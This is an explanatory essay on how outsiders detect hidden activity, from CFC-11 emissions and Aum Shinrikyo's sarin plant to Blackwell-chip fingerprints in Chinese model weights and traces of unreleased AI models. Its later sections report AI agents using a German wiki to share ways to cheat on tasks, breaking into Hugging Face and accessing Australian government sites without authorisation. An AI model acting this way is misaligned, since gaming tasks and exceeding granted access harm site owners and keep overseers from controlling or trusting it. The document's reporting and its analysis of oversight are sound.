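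Nobody tested the product until then. The Environmental Investigation Agency's *Montreal Protocol must adapt fast to crack down on illegal ozone-killer CFCs* reported late in 2018 that laboratory analysis had found CFC-11 in foam samples from companies the campaigners had already investigated. The foam had been on sale for years, and a suitable laboratory could have detected the gas at any time, but builders buy insulation to keep out the cold and have no reason to analyse its chemical content.

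The Chinese government's own searches found much less. Of 19 foam companies checked, 12 were clean, one had CFC-11 and six remained under investigation, according to an account from China's London embassy described in the Environmental Investigation Agency's *Illegal CFC-11 production*. A wider sweep of 1,172 companies uncovered two production sites, in Liaoning and Henan provinces, and officials seized 29.9 tonnes of CFC-11, according to Cooling Post, a trade news site. In unannounced inspections the following summer, inspectors discovered that a single firm had bought and used 849.5 tonnes, Cooling Post reported.

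Rigby, Park and colleagues (2019), in *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations*, traced the gas with two stations much closer to the source, one on a South Korean island and the other on a Japanese one. They compared frequent readings with models of the wind to work out where each plume had come from. Emissions from eastern mainland China were 7,000 ± 3,000 tonnes a year higher in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, with the increase mainly around Shandong and Hebei provinces. This accounted for at least 40% to 60% of the global increase. Nobody has located the rest, partly because large areas of the world have no station near enough to detect emissions there.

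*A decline in global CFC-11 emissions during 2018−2019* (Montzka, Dutton and colleagues, 2021) reported that emissions fell by 18,000 ± 6,000 tonnes in a single year, to about 52,000 tonnes in 2019, similar to their level before the increase. Eastern China contributed roughly 60% (± 30 percentage points) of the fall. The paper also used a better correction for the winds to estimate the original increase at 13,000 ± 7,000 tonnes, which supported the early estimate.

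The scientists attribute the fall mainly to stricter enforcement in China and elsewhere. Publicity very likely helped, but it may not fully explain the fall. Eastern China had also been emitting more than expected of carbon tetrachloride, a raw material for CFC-11, and of CFC-12, which factories tend to make alongside CFC-11. Those emissions fell one to two years before CFC-11 emissions did, so some CFC-11 production may have stopped before the 2018 paper appeared, while the gas kept escaping from foam that factories had already made.

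Atmospheric measurements also give an estimate of the total that doesn't depend on who got caught, which the fraud studies had to construct from Andersen's collapse. Between 2010 and mid-2018, according to official figures in China Daily, the Chinese authorities dealt with 14 cases involving CFC-11 and seized 84 tonnes. The extra emissions from eastern China for 2014–2017 alone were about 28,000 tonnes, more than 300 times as much. The comparison slightly understates what enforcement achieved, because a raid seizes only the gas on the premises but also stops the plant from making more. Even so, ordinary enforcement had evidently missed most of the activity, and its records alone could not have shown this.

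### Why air samples did the work of product tests

CFC-11 was a nearly ideal substance to look for. It has no natural source, and it stays in the air for decades, long enough for winds to spread it around the world. Scientists can therefore estimate total global emissions from measurements at a dozen remote stations. They had been measuring CFC-11 since the 1970s and knew what to expect. Essentially no new production was permitted, so they had to distinguish illegal gas only from leakage from old products, not from a large legal output.

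The factories also could not easily avoid releasing CFC-11. Montzka and colleagues cite industry estimates that 4% to 10% of the gas escapes when a plant makes it and 17% to 50% when a manufacturer uses it to blow foam. Even if a company lied to inspectors and sold only to trusted customers, much of its gas would still end up in air that anybody may sample. Someone who buys a product to test it has to choose the right product and the right test, whereas the same few instruments covered every CFC-11 producer at once, including any that nobody suspected.

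The method was weak at attribution, because the stations measured everyone's combined emissions. Tracing these to particular companies and provinces took undercover visits and another year of modelling. The method also worked only for large emissions. Scientists first had to detect a change of about one part per trillion a year in a total of roughly 230, less than half of one percent, and they needed several years to be confident of it. An operation a hundredth of the size would have been too small to detect given the uncertainty. The stations also could not detect gas that stayed in the foam, so total unreported production for 2013–2018 remains very uncertain, at somewhere between 25,000 and 100,000 tonnes a year.

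Investigators looking for covert AI training lack most of these advantages. Training releases heat, but so does all other computing in data centres, and there is no worldwide stock of heat from training that should be close to zero.

### Aum Shinrikyo's sarin plant

Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious sect, made the nerve agent sarin for its own use, whereas CFC-11 was an ingredient of something that companies sold. The sect had about 10,000 followers in Japan, plenty of money and a number of young science graduates. One of its chemists produced a first small batch in November 1993. The sect was also equipping a building, Satyan 7, in the village of Kamikuishiki near Mount Fuji, to produce 70 tonnes of sarin. The plant never worked properly, but laboratory batches were enough to kill people.

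Outsiders had already missed a strange sign in the summer of 1993, when residents of a Tokyo neighbourhood complained of a foul smell from the sect's building there. The sect refused to let officials in, so the officials collected fluid from the outside wall. The fluid came from an attempt to spread anthrax, which failed because the sect used a harmless vaccine strain. Scientists identified the bacteria in the stored sample only years later, after the sect's crimes were well known.

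On the night of 27 June 1994, members of the sect released sarin in the city of Matsumoto, near the homes of judges hearing a land dispute against it. Seven people died soon afterwards and an eighth in 2008. Police chemists identified the sarin within a week, so the authorities knew that somebody in Japan could make it. But detectives concentrated on Yoshiyuki Kono, a local man who had raised the alarm and kept chemicals at home. Much of the press treated him as guilty, although his wife was among the victims and sarin cannot be made from garden chemicals.

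The next sign came on 9 July in Kamikuishiki, the sect's own village, where people complained of a choking smell near the sect's buildings and vegetation withered. Police also traced purchases of the chemicals needed for sarin to companies that the sect controlled. In the autumn they took soil from near the site, and in November the national police laboratory found residue that sarin leaves when it breaks down. Like CFC-11 in new foam, this residue had no ordinary explanation. The sect's explanation was that its enemies had been attacking it with poison gas.

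By the end of November 1994, the police knew of an attack, had a trail of purchases, and had chemical evidence from beside the suspected plant. They did not search the plant until 22 March 1995.

The newspaper Yomiuri Shimbun reported the soil result on 1 January, before the police acted. Fearing a raid, the sect destroyed most of its sarin and chemicals and disguised the plant as a shrine. A scholar of religion who visited soon afterwards left believing it was a place of worship. The publicity had stopped the project to make sarin by the tonne, but the sect had kept some of a key ingredient. When it learned that the police were preparing to search its premises, it used that ingredient to make a few more litres in a small laboratory. On 20 March, its members released the sarin on five Tokyo subway trains. The attack killed 14 people, by the present count, and injured more than 5,000.

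Several things had slowed the police. Matsumoto and Kamikuishiki were in different prefectures with separate forces, and Tokyo's much larger force had no case of its own until sect members abducted a man in the capital at the end of February. The sect was a registered religious organisation, and officials were wary of appearing to persecute a religion. Police also had to obtain protective suits and learn to use them before they could enter a building that might contain nerve gas. Making sarin was not in itself a crime in Japan until parliament passed a law against it in April 1995, a month after the subway attack.

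## What published model weights reveal about training

The closest AI counterpart to the Volkswagen road tests is an analysis of model weights that Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, published in November 2026. Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell* examined publicly downloadable models and found signs that four Chinese developers had started six of them on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which need a US licence for export to China. DePue relied only on weights that the developers had published themselves, not on informants, photographs or shipping records.

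This was a case of a hidden method. The models were public, but the developers had not said which chips they used.

### How a chip leaves its mark on a new model

A new model's weights start as random values, which a computer produces with a pseudorandom number generator. The generator takes a starting number, called a seed, and calculates from it a long series of numbers with no visible pattern. The same seed always gives the same series, so engineers can repeat an experiment.

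An AI chip fills in billions of weights quickly by dividing the job among hundreds of thousands of threads, which run in parallel. *What the Blackwell fingerprint in Chinese AI models means* (Owen, 2026) explains that PyTorch, a widely used program for building models, assigns 2,048 threads to each of the chip's processor cores when the job is large enough. Chips with different numbers of cores therefore use different numbers of threads.

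| Nvidia chip | Processor cores | Threads |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper generation: H100 SXM, H200, H800 | 132 | 270,336 |
| Blackwell generation: B200, B300 | 148 | 303,104 |
| Blackwell generation: GB200, GB300 | 152 | 311,296 |

The thread count determines where each number ends up. If three clerks take turns filling a row of boxes, each copying from their own list, clerk A fills boxes 1, 4 and 7, clerk B fills 2, 5 and 8, and clerk C fills 3, 6 and 9. With a fourth clerk in the rotation, A's second number moves from box 4 to box 5, and A's third from box 7 to box 9. The lists haven't changed, but after the first three boxes no number is in its old place. In the same way, two kinds of chip given the same seed produce different starting weights, and the arrangement of those weights shows how many threads generated them.

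Training then changes some weights more than others. Weights for words that never occur in the training data stay almost exactly at their starting values. Most of the others keep only a faint statistical connection to their starting values.

Developers had little reason to think anyone could use these remnants. In the PyTorch help forum thread *Load Pytorch weights and see what seed it was trained on*, a user asked whether a model's weights would show which seed its developer had used. The answer was no, unless the developer had stored the seed.

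### Six trillion combinations

DePue had to search for the seed and the thread count together, testing roughly 6 trillion combinations of seed and layout to find the one whose starting weights best matched the traces in the finished model. That combination then had to match other weights that the search had not used, without further adjustment.

With so many attempts, some wrong combination is bound to look good by luck. Statisticians measure how far a result stands above ordinary random variation in units called sigma. As a rule of thumb, the best of N unrelated attempts will reach about

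√(2 ln N) sigma

For 6 trillion attempts this comes to 7.7 sigma, close to Unemployment Labs' figure of about 8. The strongest evidence for each of the six models ranged from 49 to 1,385 sigma, and the weakest test in the analysis reached 20, so luck is not a plausible explanation for the matches.

However, a high sigma cannot rule out another kind of chip that produces the same layout. The researchers confirmed that AMD's MI300X gives the same arrangement of numbers as a Blackwell chip when users configure it to run with 148 or 152 of its processing units. To tell the two makers apart, they looked at small differences in how the chips perform a single calculation. Of 377 values in DeepSeek-V4-Flash where the makers' results differ, the published weights matched Nvidia's result in 363 and AMD's in none.

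That test was inconclusive for the other five models. The researchers still consider AMD chips very unlikely, because a developer would have had to set up a whole cluster in an unusual way. Using AMD's MI300X would not make the developers look much better, since the US also restricts its export to China.

Small numerical differences between chips helped to identify the chip manufacturer for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. These differences usually make a training run harder to check. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* treats them as an obstacle because they stop an auditor from repeating a run exactly on a different type of chip.

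### Tests against known answers

Developers had publicly named the hardware for 24 of the models that DePue examined, and the method's result matched in every case. One was Nvidia's Nemotron-3 Ultra. Its technical report lists the GB200 for one phase of training, and its weights matched the 152-core layout. These 24 matches are good evidence for the method, but they don't rule out some errors. A method that was wrong 12% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of getting all 24 right.

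According to Antipov (2026), in *Шесть нейросетей выдали тайну, которую их разработчики предпочли не раскрывать*, the most direct check used real chips. DePue ran standard PyTorch on a B300 and compared the output with 469 selected rows of numbers from DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The chip reproduced 461 of them with a correlation above 0.99, and 445 were identical to the last bit. An older H100 could not reproduce them. For Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, a GB200 reproduced all 13 rows that had survived training.

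Each developer's earlier models provided another comparison.

| Developer | Last model matching Hopper | Models matching Blackwell |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-V3, December 2024 | V4-Flash and V4-Pro, April 2026 |
| Moonshot AI | Kimi K2.5, January 2026 | Kimi K3, July 2026, and K3.1-Pro, November 2026 |
| MiniMax | MiniMax-M2.7, April 2026 | MiniMax-M3, June 2026 |
| Ant Group | Ling-3.0-flash, August 2026 | Ling-3.1-flash, October 2026 |

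All four developers moved from the older chips to the newer ones, as expected if the method works. The newest readable models from Alibaba, Zhipu, Tencent, Xiaomi and StepFun still matched Hopper, so the method does not simply mistake Chinese models for Blackwell models. Meituan says it trained LongCat-2.0 on a different kind of AI chip, and DePue found no Nvidia trace in that model. These companies serve as a comparison group, as the largely compliant BMW did in the California road tests.

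Most of Kimi K2.7-Code, which Moonshot released six weeks before K3, descends from weights that match Hopper, but a small part matches the B200 or B300. The method can therefore sometimes detect a change of hardware within one model's history. It can also link models to each other. K3.1-Pro has the same seed as K3, so it may be K3 with further training.

### From a model's size to the size of its cluster

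The trace identifies a kind of chip but does not count chips. To estimate how many the developers used, Unemployment Labs started from a standard formula for the computation in a training run:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the model's weights, and tokens are the words and fragments of words in its training data. For each token, training takes about two operations per weight to produce an output (a multiplication and an addition) and about four more to work out how to adjust that weight. Many large models are divided into parts and use only a few of them for each token, so an estimate of training computation should count only the active parameters. Codepointer's *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier* reports that Kimi K3 has 2.78 trillion parameters but activates 104 billion per token. Using the total would make the estimate about 27 times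 too high.

Here is how the estimate might go for K3, assuming 25 trillion training tokens.

1. The training run needs 6 × 104 billion × 25 trillion operations, or about 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP.
2. A GB200-class chip can do about 2.5 × 10^15 operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic. At 35% of that speed, the share that Unemployment Labs assumes, it does about 8.8 × 10^14.
3. One chip would therefore need about 1.8 × 10^10 seconds, or 565 years.
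4. To finish in 75 days, or about 6.5 million seconds, the developer would need around 2,750 chips.

That falls within the analysis's best estimate of 2,000 to 3,000 chips over two to three months. The full range is wide, at 1,000 to 8,000 chips, because the result depends on how Moonshot trained the model. In this example, using faster 8-bit arithmetic throughout would halve the result, and training on twice as many tokens would double it. Antipov, describing the same analysis, gives about 4,500 chips for K3 and reports that DePue has little confidence in the estimates of size and cost.

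The formula does work when the inputs are good. For DeepSeek-V3 it gives 2,000 to 2,500 chips, and DeepSeek disclosed 2,048.

| Model | Blackwell chips, best estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 2,000–3,000 | 1,000–8,000 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 2,000–2,500 | 750–6,000 |
| Ling-3.1-flash | 1,100–1,650 | 400–6,500 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 1,000–1,500 | 250–4,500 |
| MiniMax-M3 | 500–600 | 200–2,000 |

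At about $70,000 per chip, the largest of these clusters would cost $150 million to $200 million. This estimate covers only the final training runs, not the experiments before them.

The same formula could show whether a published model had broken a compute threshold, but it requires the number of training tokens. Anyone who downloads K3 can count its parameters exactly, but the token count is not in the weights and has to come from the developer or from a guess. K3 would cross a threshold of 10^24 FLOP after only 1.6 trillion tokens, so a developer could hardly claim to have stayed below it. It would cross 10^25 FLOP after 16 trillion tokens, and at that threshold a false count from the developer could make an illegal model appear legal.

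### What the Blackwell trace leaves open

The trace shows where a developer created the starting weights. The developer could then have trained the model on another machine or on a mixture of chips, but that would be odd without a reason, since the program that starts a training run normally creates the weights too. It is therefore reasonable to infer, though not certain, that the model was trained on Blackwell chips.

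Press coverage tended to drop the distinction between starting a model and training it. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers allege DeepSeek, Kimi, and other Chinese AI models were trained* described strong evidence that the developers had used the chips for training. The analysis is partly responsible, because its summary makes the distinction but its first finding is that the six models read "as Blackwell-trained".

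The weights also contain no information about where the chips were, and until late November 2026 legality depended largely on their location. A Chinese company could not import Blackwell chips without a US licence, but it could rent them abroad. One investor said in China Money Network's *China's AI Ambitions Test US Curbs on Nvidia Chips* (2026), "US export controls restrict where a chip is shipped, not who uses it". Renting was common. *Jensen Huang is back* (Kok, Yew and Ng, 2026) cites an estimate that overseas data centres supply about 30% of the AI computing power available to Chinese firms.

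Other evidence about location is mixed. Bloomberg's *DeepSeek Has Used Banned Nvidia Chips, The Information Says* (2025) relayed a claim from unnamed sources that smugglers had installed Blackwell chips in data centres abroad, waited for them to pass inspection, then dismantled them and shipped them to China for DeepSeek. A US official later said that DeepSeek's chips were probably in Inner Mongolia. Tom's Hardware reported that Michael Kratsios, a White House adviser, said Moonshot had acquired servers with GB300 chips and had also used GB300s in Thailand. Acquiring the servers could be a violation, but using the chips in Thailand was apparently legal at the time.

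DePue's results support part of what Kratsios said. If Moonshot started K3 on GB300s, the weights should match the 152-core layout rather than the 132-core or 148-core ones, and they do. But chips in Thailand would leave the same trace as smuggled chips in China.

Four days after DePue's analysis appeared, the US Commerce Department announced a rule against this kind of remote access. The Select Committee on the CCP welcomed it in *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026). Since 19 November, data centres outside the US have needed a licence to provide Chinese clients with significant computing power. A Blackwell trace in a Chinese model whose training began after that date would be much stronger evidence of a violation, because the developer would normally have needed a licence whether it imported the chips or rented them. An investigator would still have to show when training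 began and that nobody had a licence.

The trace is even less useful for the legal question with older chips. Nvidia made the H800, a version of the H100, for the Chinese market after the US banned the H100 there. Both chips have 132 cores, so the method cannot distinguish them.

### Replies and replications

DePue published the code for the checks along with samples of the weights, so other people can repeat part of the work. Antipov reported that, as of 16 November, nobody had independently confirmed all the findings. Replication should be fairly easy, because the models are free to download and anyone can rent the relevant chips by the hour.

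Nvidia had already said, when asked about the earlier smuggling allegation, that it had seen no evidence of such smuggling, which "seems far-fetched", but that it followed up any tip. DeepSeek did not respond to a request for comment. Nvidia's statement does not address the numbers in the weights. A developer that wanted to rebut the analysis could name the chips it used and show its records, or explain how else the weights acquired a Blackwell layout.

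### A developer that expects the test

A developer that knows about this method could remove the traces before publishing a model. Reuters' *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban* (2026) reports that a US official predicted in February that DeepSeek would remove technical indicators that might reveal its use of American chips. Two months later, DeepSeek released both V4 models with this trace intact. Either it did not try to remove such indicators, or it looked for others and missed this one.

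A fingerprint method, like the official emissions test, is easier to defeat once its details are public, so future developers will be better prepared to evade it. Failing to find a Blackwell trace will then be much weaker evidence that a model wasn't trained on Blackwell chips, though finding one will still be evidence that it was.

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it no longer controls the copies, so researchers can test them with methods invented after the release. The developer can prepare for tests it already knows about, but not for these later ones. DeepSeek-V3, for example, had been public for almost two years when DePue's method revealed the hardware used to train it.

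### Models that outsiders can only query

Many developers keep their weights private and let customers query the model over the internet. Outsiders then see only the model's answers, which do not contain the starting values that DePue used, and they cannot count the parameters. They can test the model's abilities and estimate its training computation from its scores, but Epoch AI found that this method has large errors.

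A model's answers can also help identify it. In 2025 Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese presented LLMmap, a tool that identifies the language model behind an application by sending it carefully chosen questions. With as few as eight questions, it could tell 42 model versions apart with more than 95% accuracy. The same year, Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena tested whether one model descends from another by checking whether their outputs agree more than those of unrelated models. Across more than 600 fairly small models, 90% to 95% of the connections they reported were real, and they found 80% to 90% of all the real connections.

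Such tests would help trace copies. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) warned in a joint report on Chinese AI that people can download a model, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing its origin. The committee said these adapted copies are far harder to trace than a piece of equipment is to locate.

Tests that compare a model with known models are less useful for finding one that a developer trained from scratch in secret. Such a model isn't derived from any model in the collection, so a tester can learn only that it doesn't match anything. Sometimes that would be enough to justify an investigation. For example, if a company claimed that its service ran on a particular published model, but the answers clearly came from something else, an authority could ask what the company was actually running.

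A close match between two models' answers is also ambiguous. It might mean that a company copied the weights, or only that it trained its model on the other model's answers, which makes the two resemble each other even though they share no weights. According to the House Homeland Security Committee, federal investigations found that major Chinese developers had used proxy networks and fraudulent accounts to collect answers from American models for this purpose. Weights can settle the question more firmly, because imitating K3's answers would not give another model K3's seed.

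The biggest difference between a downloaded model and one behind an online service is who controls it during testing. A downloaded model is like the rented Jetta, because the developer does not know who is testing it and cannot interfere. A model behind an online service stays on the developer's machines, so the developer can see every question, refuse a customer, or replace the model overnight. It could also give suspected testers a different model from everyone else, much as Volkswagen's cars behaved differently when tested on rollers.

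| What outsiders want to know | If they have the weights | If they have only answers |
|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | Exact count | Rough guess |
| Kind of chip the model started on | Sometimes, if traces survive | Not from these tests |
| Descent from a known model | Strong evidence, such as a shared seed | Probable, but imitation can mislead |
| Abilities | They can test them in private | They can test what the developer chooses to serve |
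| Whether the evidence will last | Yes, in every copy | Only until the developer changes the model |

### When there are neither weights nor answers

None of these methods works if a developer neither publishes nor serves its model. An authority cannot count the parameters, which are the first input to the formula for training computation. It cannot compare the model with known ones, or notice that a company's new system is better than its declared computing power should allow. It also loses the help of people like DePue, who need neither legal powers nor the developer's cooperation.

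The delay would also be longer. DePue's method identified the hardware behind K3.1-Pro in the same month that Moonshot released the model. Nobody could have done that before the release, and if a developer keeps a model in-house, the wait could last indefinitely.

An unsold model, stored in a file on the developer's own computers, may still contain the same kind of trace as K3. An inspector who seized a copy could read the trace, and so could anyone who received a leaked copy from an employee. But the inspector would first need to learn which building to enter from some source other than the model.

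## What an unsold model can still reveal

Inspectors might still find the owner of an unsold model once the owner uses it. An owner who has spent hundreds of millions of dollars on a model will want to use it, and most uses affect somebody else, such as a competitor, a customer or the victim of a break-in. If outsiders can see those effects, it matters less that inspectors have no copy of the model to test.

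Events in 2026 support this objection. Outsiders found thousands of messages that OpenAI's agents had left on a public website, and an AI company detected a break-in by a model that OpenAI never intended to release. (An agent is an AI model that works through a task by itself, taking actions such as searching the web or running programs.) But people already knew that OpenAI was training models. Connecting a strange message or a break-in to an unknown developer is much harder. AI research, probably the most valuable use of a secret model, is also one of the hardest uses for outsiders to notice.

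### Five uses and their traces

A secret model could do AI research, writing code and running experiments to help build its successor. An outsider who could see everything the developer did would notice it progressing faster than expected from its staff and chips. But outsiders usually judge progress from releases and papers, and a hidden developer doesn't have to produce either.

Some of this research may get out by accident or carelessness. The blogger Mowshowitz describes an unreleased OpenAI model that contributed code to a public project, and later record-setting runs used that code. Anyone could have read it, but good code is weak evidence of which model wrote it.

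*Trading* can pay for a model without any customers. Ten thousand H100s cost roughly $310 million. To earn that back in three years, the owner needs about $100 million a year in extra profit. On a fund of $10 billion, that is an extra return of one percentage point. The number of years before an outsider could distinguish such a return from luck is roughly

(2 × typical yearly variation ÷ extra return)²

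If luck alone moves the fund's results by five percentage points in a typical year, the outsider would need 100 years of results to distinguish the owner's extra gains from luck. A larger gain of ten extra points a year would stand out after about one year. Even then, the outsider would know only that the fund was good at trading, and many funds already use lawful AI.

*Cyber operations* are easier to notice because a break-in leaves records on the victim's computers, and the victim has good reason to examine them. The speed of an attack and the number of actions happening at once may show that software carried it out. Investigators would still have to work out which model was used and who was running it, since a criminal could have used a model that anyone can download.

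Outsiders can often check *scientific results* without learning where they came from. If an unknown author publishes a correct proof of a famous conjecture, other mathematicians can confirm it and still not know whether a person, a public model or a secret one found it. The public has learned about unreleased models' mathematical work because developers wanted credit for it. In July 2025, OpenAI announced that an experimental model had solved five of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad. It published the proofs and said it would not release a model that good at mathematics for several months. A developer hiding from a ban would not make such an announcement. It might want to patent a drug or material that its model had designed, but patent offices generally publish applications only after 18 months, and the application would name a human inventor.

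The last use is *selling the model's work without naming the model*. A company could deliver software or legal drafts as the work of its staff. Its customers would have thousands of samples of the model's output to compare with the output of known models. But human editing would make the comparison less reliable, and the company could say that, like many companies, it used a lawful model.

A tax inspector might notice that 20 employees were doing the work of 500. Suppose that one company in a thousand has a secret model, that 90% of those companies show this sign, and that 2% of innocent companies show it too, because they are unusually efficient or use unnamed subcontractors. For every thousand companies, the inspector would then have about 21 suspects, around 20 of them innocent. That list is short enough to investigate, but the sign alone would not justify a penalty.

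In all five uses, a secret model is more conspicuous the more it outperforms the models everyone else is allowed to use. When public models are improving quickly, this advantage may last only months. Under an effective ban, lawful models would improve more slowly, so a secret model might become more conspicuous every year unless its owner held it back.

### Messages on a German wiki

DseWiki is a little-used German website for programmers that anyone can edit. OpenAI's agents first tried to edit it and some related sites on 11 May 2026 and first succeeded on 24 May, according to the technology site tbreak. They eventually made more than 15,000 edits, turning the site into a message board where they shared answers and ways to cheat on their tasks.

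The site's moderator noticed the posts on 2 June and took them for spam. Business Today (2026) reports that the moderator spent part of every evening for six weeks deleting pages one at a time. At the peak, the agents were creating about 400 pages a day and the moderator was deleting about 100. So an outsider saw this trace of the agents' activity within nine days, but had no reason to think it came from inside an AI laboratory.

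In late August, Sydney Von Arx, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Nightingale, and Cormac Slade Byrd, a trader turned AI researcher, were searching the web for signs of unauthorised agent activity when they recognised the posts as an example. They had no tip-off and no access to OpenAI's systems (Stan, 2026, *Nobody's monitoring caught OpenAI's German wiki breakout*). The moderator had deleted pages, but the researchers rebuilt them from the wiki's edit history, according to SiliconANGLE. Reuters broke the story on 4 September in *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring* (Seetharaman and Satter).

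It is less clear when OpenAI knew. Two people familiar with the matter told Seetharaman and Satter that company officials had learned of it "weeks ago". The researchers suspected an earlier date, because visitors from internet addresses linked to OpenAI had looked at the wiki on 21 June and the edits stopped the next day. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI and the Wiki Incident*, also concludes from this that the company knew before its agents broke into Hugging Face in July. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, reports that OpenAI did not say in its public statement when it found out. The European Commission confirmed that it had received an incident report from the company, but would not say when.

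The public therefore learned of the activity 103 days after the first successful edit. If the researchers are right about what the visits on 21 June mean, somebody at OpenAI had known for 75 days by then. According to Nolan, a member of Congress said that he and a colleague had written to OpenAI after the Hugging Face break-in to ask about similar cases, and that the company had refused to answer.

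### Tying the messages to OpenAI

The researchers had several clues to who owned the agents, some much stronger than others. About half of the accounts had suggestive names such as "OpenAIResearcher", but anyone can choose a user name. Public server logs showed that much of the activity came from Microsoft's Azure cloud service, which OpenAI sometimes uses, as do many other customers. The visits from OpenAI addresses were better evidence, especially as the editing stopped so soon afterwards. Confirmation from people who knew about the incident, followed by OpenAI's acknowledgement, settled the matter.

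The evidence is much less clear about which model the agents were running. Seetharaman and Satter report that the agents were working on technical questions of the kind AI companies use to train and test models. Nolan describes the work as evaluation, and Mowshowitz describes it as ordinary web searching. But tbreak notes that the researchers' report does not establish which training or evaluation task was involved. Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* reproduces a statement in which OpenAI called the episode "an instance of misalignment", meaning that the models had not done what the company intended. OpenAI also said that the field had no clear standard for reporting such behaviour in "training, evaluation, and deployment", so its statement is consistent with any of the three.

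An unreleased model would fit the dates. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that in May and June the company began training several research models that it did not intend to release. It used reinforcement learning, which has a model attempt tasks and adjusts its weights to make successful behaviour more likely. The account does not mention the wiki, however. Judging by their questions, the agents were probably in training or testing, but it is unproven that they ran an unreleased model.

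The wiki shows that training can produce evidence outside the developer's buildings. Early in a training run, a language model learns from stored text and needs no outside contact. Later, it may practise tasks as an agent, and if the developer gives it internet access, some of that practice happens on other people's websites. This can leave traces while the weights are still changing, whereas trading profits or anonymous consulting work would normally come after training.

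### More websites, fewer names

Once the wiki was public, other people knew what to look for. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) describes how Jonas Wiedermann-Möller, an independent researcher in Germany, gave the published data to his own AI agent and had it search for the same odd names and repeated phrases. Within hours, he was sharing new sites. Fortune (2026) reported on 9 September that outside researchers had found agent activity on 12 more websites. A day later, Axios reported that a group of volunteers had counted at least 14, including a wiki for a high-school chemistry class.

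Most of the finds were small, and much of the evidence had no independent confirmation. More importantly, the volunteers could read what the agents had written but could not trace most of the new sites to any company.

Like the air samples in the CFC-11 case, a search of the web covers every developer at once but does little to identify which one is responsible. Lawful AI agents also post on the web all the time, so an authority could rarely assume that an unexplained message came from a forbidden model.

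### The break-in at Hugging Face

The July break-in at Hugging Face, the site for sharing models, is a cleaner test of the argument from use. OpenAI says an internal-only research model was mainly responsible, while it was being tested on its ability to attack computer systems. A released model, GPT-5.6 Sol, played a smaller part. OpenAI never planned to sell the research model, so outsiders could not download or query it, but its actions still reached another company's servers.

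The main intrusion lasted from 11 to 13 July. When Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, neither Hugging Face nor OpenAI knew who was responsible. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a customer, to ask whether the intruders had affected its data. On 19 July an alert inside OpenAI flagged unusual activity on the company's systems. OpenAI's investigators connected this activity to the Hugging Face intrusion on 20 July, and the company announced that it was responsible on 21 July.

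Hugging Face noticed the intrusion, but OpenAI identified the culprit from its own records. Hugging Face might eventually have identified it with time and help from the police. A secret developer would not have volunteered the answer, and could have deleted its records and left the crime unsolved.

The best-known outside inquiry began after OpenAI had already identified the source of the breach. OpenAI invited two researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to examine how the agents had behaved. OpenAI also controlled their access. Nolan reports that it limited the inquiry to roughly the week of the breach and gave the investigators a few days in its offices.

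A third case from the same summer shows how easily a victim can miss such a trace. OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) admits that its models accessed Australian government websites without authorisation in June, during internal training and evaluation. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), which draws on reports in the Guardian and TechCrunch, dates the access to 18 June. OpenAI discovered the access in mid-August, during a review of old activity prompted by the Hugging Face break-in. On 10 September it told Services Australia, which runs the Medicare site, in a five-paragraph email to a public inbox. Staff read the email the next day.

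| Case | Activity | OpenAI linked it to its own models | Others learned that OpenAI was responsible | Days from first activity | How they learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German wiki | 24 May to 22 June | Probably by 21 June | 4 September | 103 | Outside researchers and Reuters |
| Australian government websites | 18 June | Mid-August | 10 September | 84 | Email from OpenAI |
| Hugging Face | 11 to 13 July | 20 July | 21 July | 10 | Announcement by OpenAI |

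The most damaging intrusion had the shortest delay, as one would expect, since a victim that has lost credentials and private data will investigate. The short delay also depended on OpenAI's willingness to come forward. Outsiders brought only the wiki to light, and that took the longest.

### What known developers choose to tell

OpenAI has also disclosed things that outsiders would have struggled to find. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) described limited internal use of a model built for long tasks. OpenAI suspended access to the model after it failed in ways that earlier tests had not caught. In September the company disclosed six more incidents (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). In some of these, agents had uploaded files to public hosting services, once as early as October 2025. Although those files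 were outside the company's own systems, the public learned of them from OpenAI, about 11 months after the earliest upload. Another incident involved notes that an unreleased model from OpenAI's Astra family wrote to itself, which outsiders would not normally see.

OpenAI now says it will publish straightforward cases within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within twelve. Complex cases, especially those involving other organisations, will take longer. The policy is voluntary and would not apply to a developer whose whole project was secret.

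Employees are another source of information. In November, Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen sources to report growing alarm about the two companies' unreleased models. *AI employees sound alarm* (Allen, 2026) summarises the finding that many employees no longer believe their companies can safely release these models, and that some think the companies should stop training new ones. The report gave the public a rough idea of what the companies had in-house, but the information came from people rather than from anything the models had done outside the companies. A secret project would also have employees, but fewer of them, and reporters would not know whom to contact.

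These cases show that unsold models and internal AI work can leave traces, but we cannot estimate from them how likely outsiders would be to catch a hidden developer. OpenAI is one of the most closely watched companies in the world. Its name was in the agents' user names, the researchers recognised its internet addresses, and reporters already had contacts among its staff. Outsiders might have none of these advantages against a hidden developer. Nobody knows how many internal projects at OpenAI or elsewhere left no traces.

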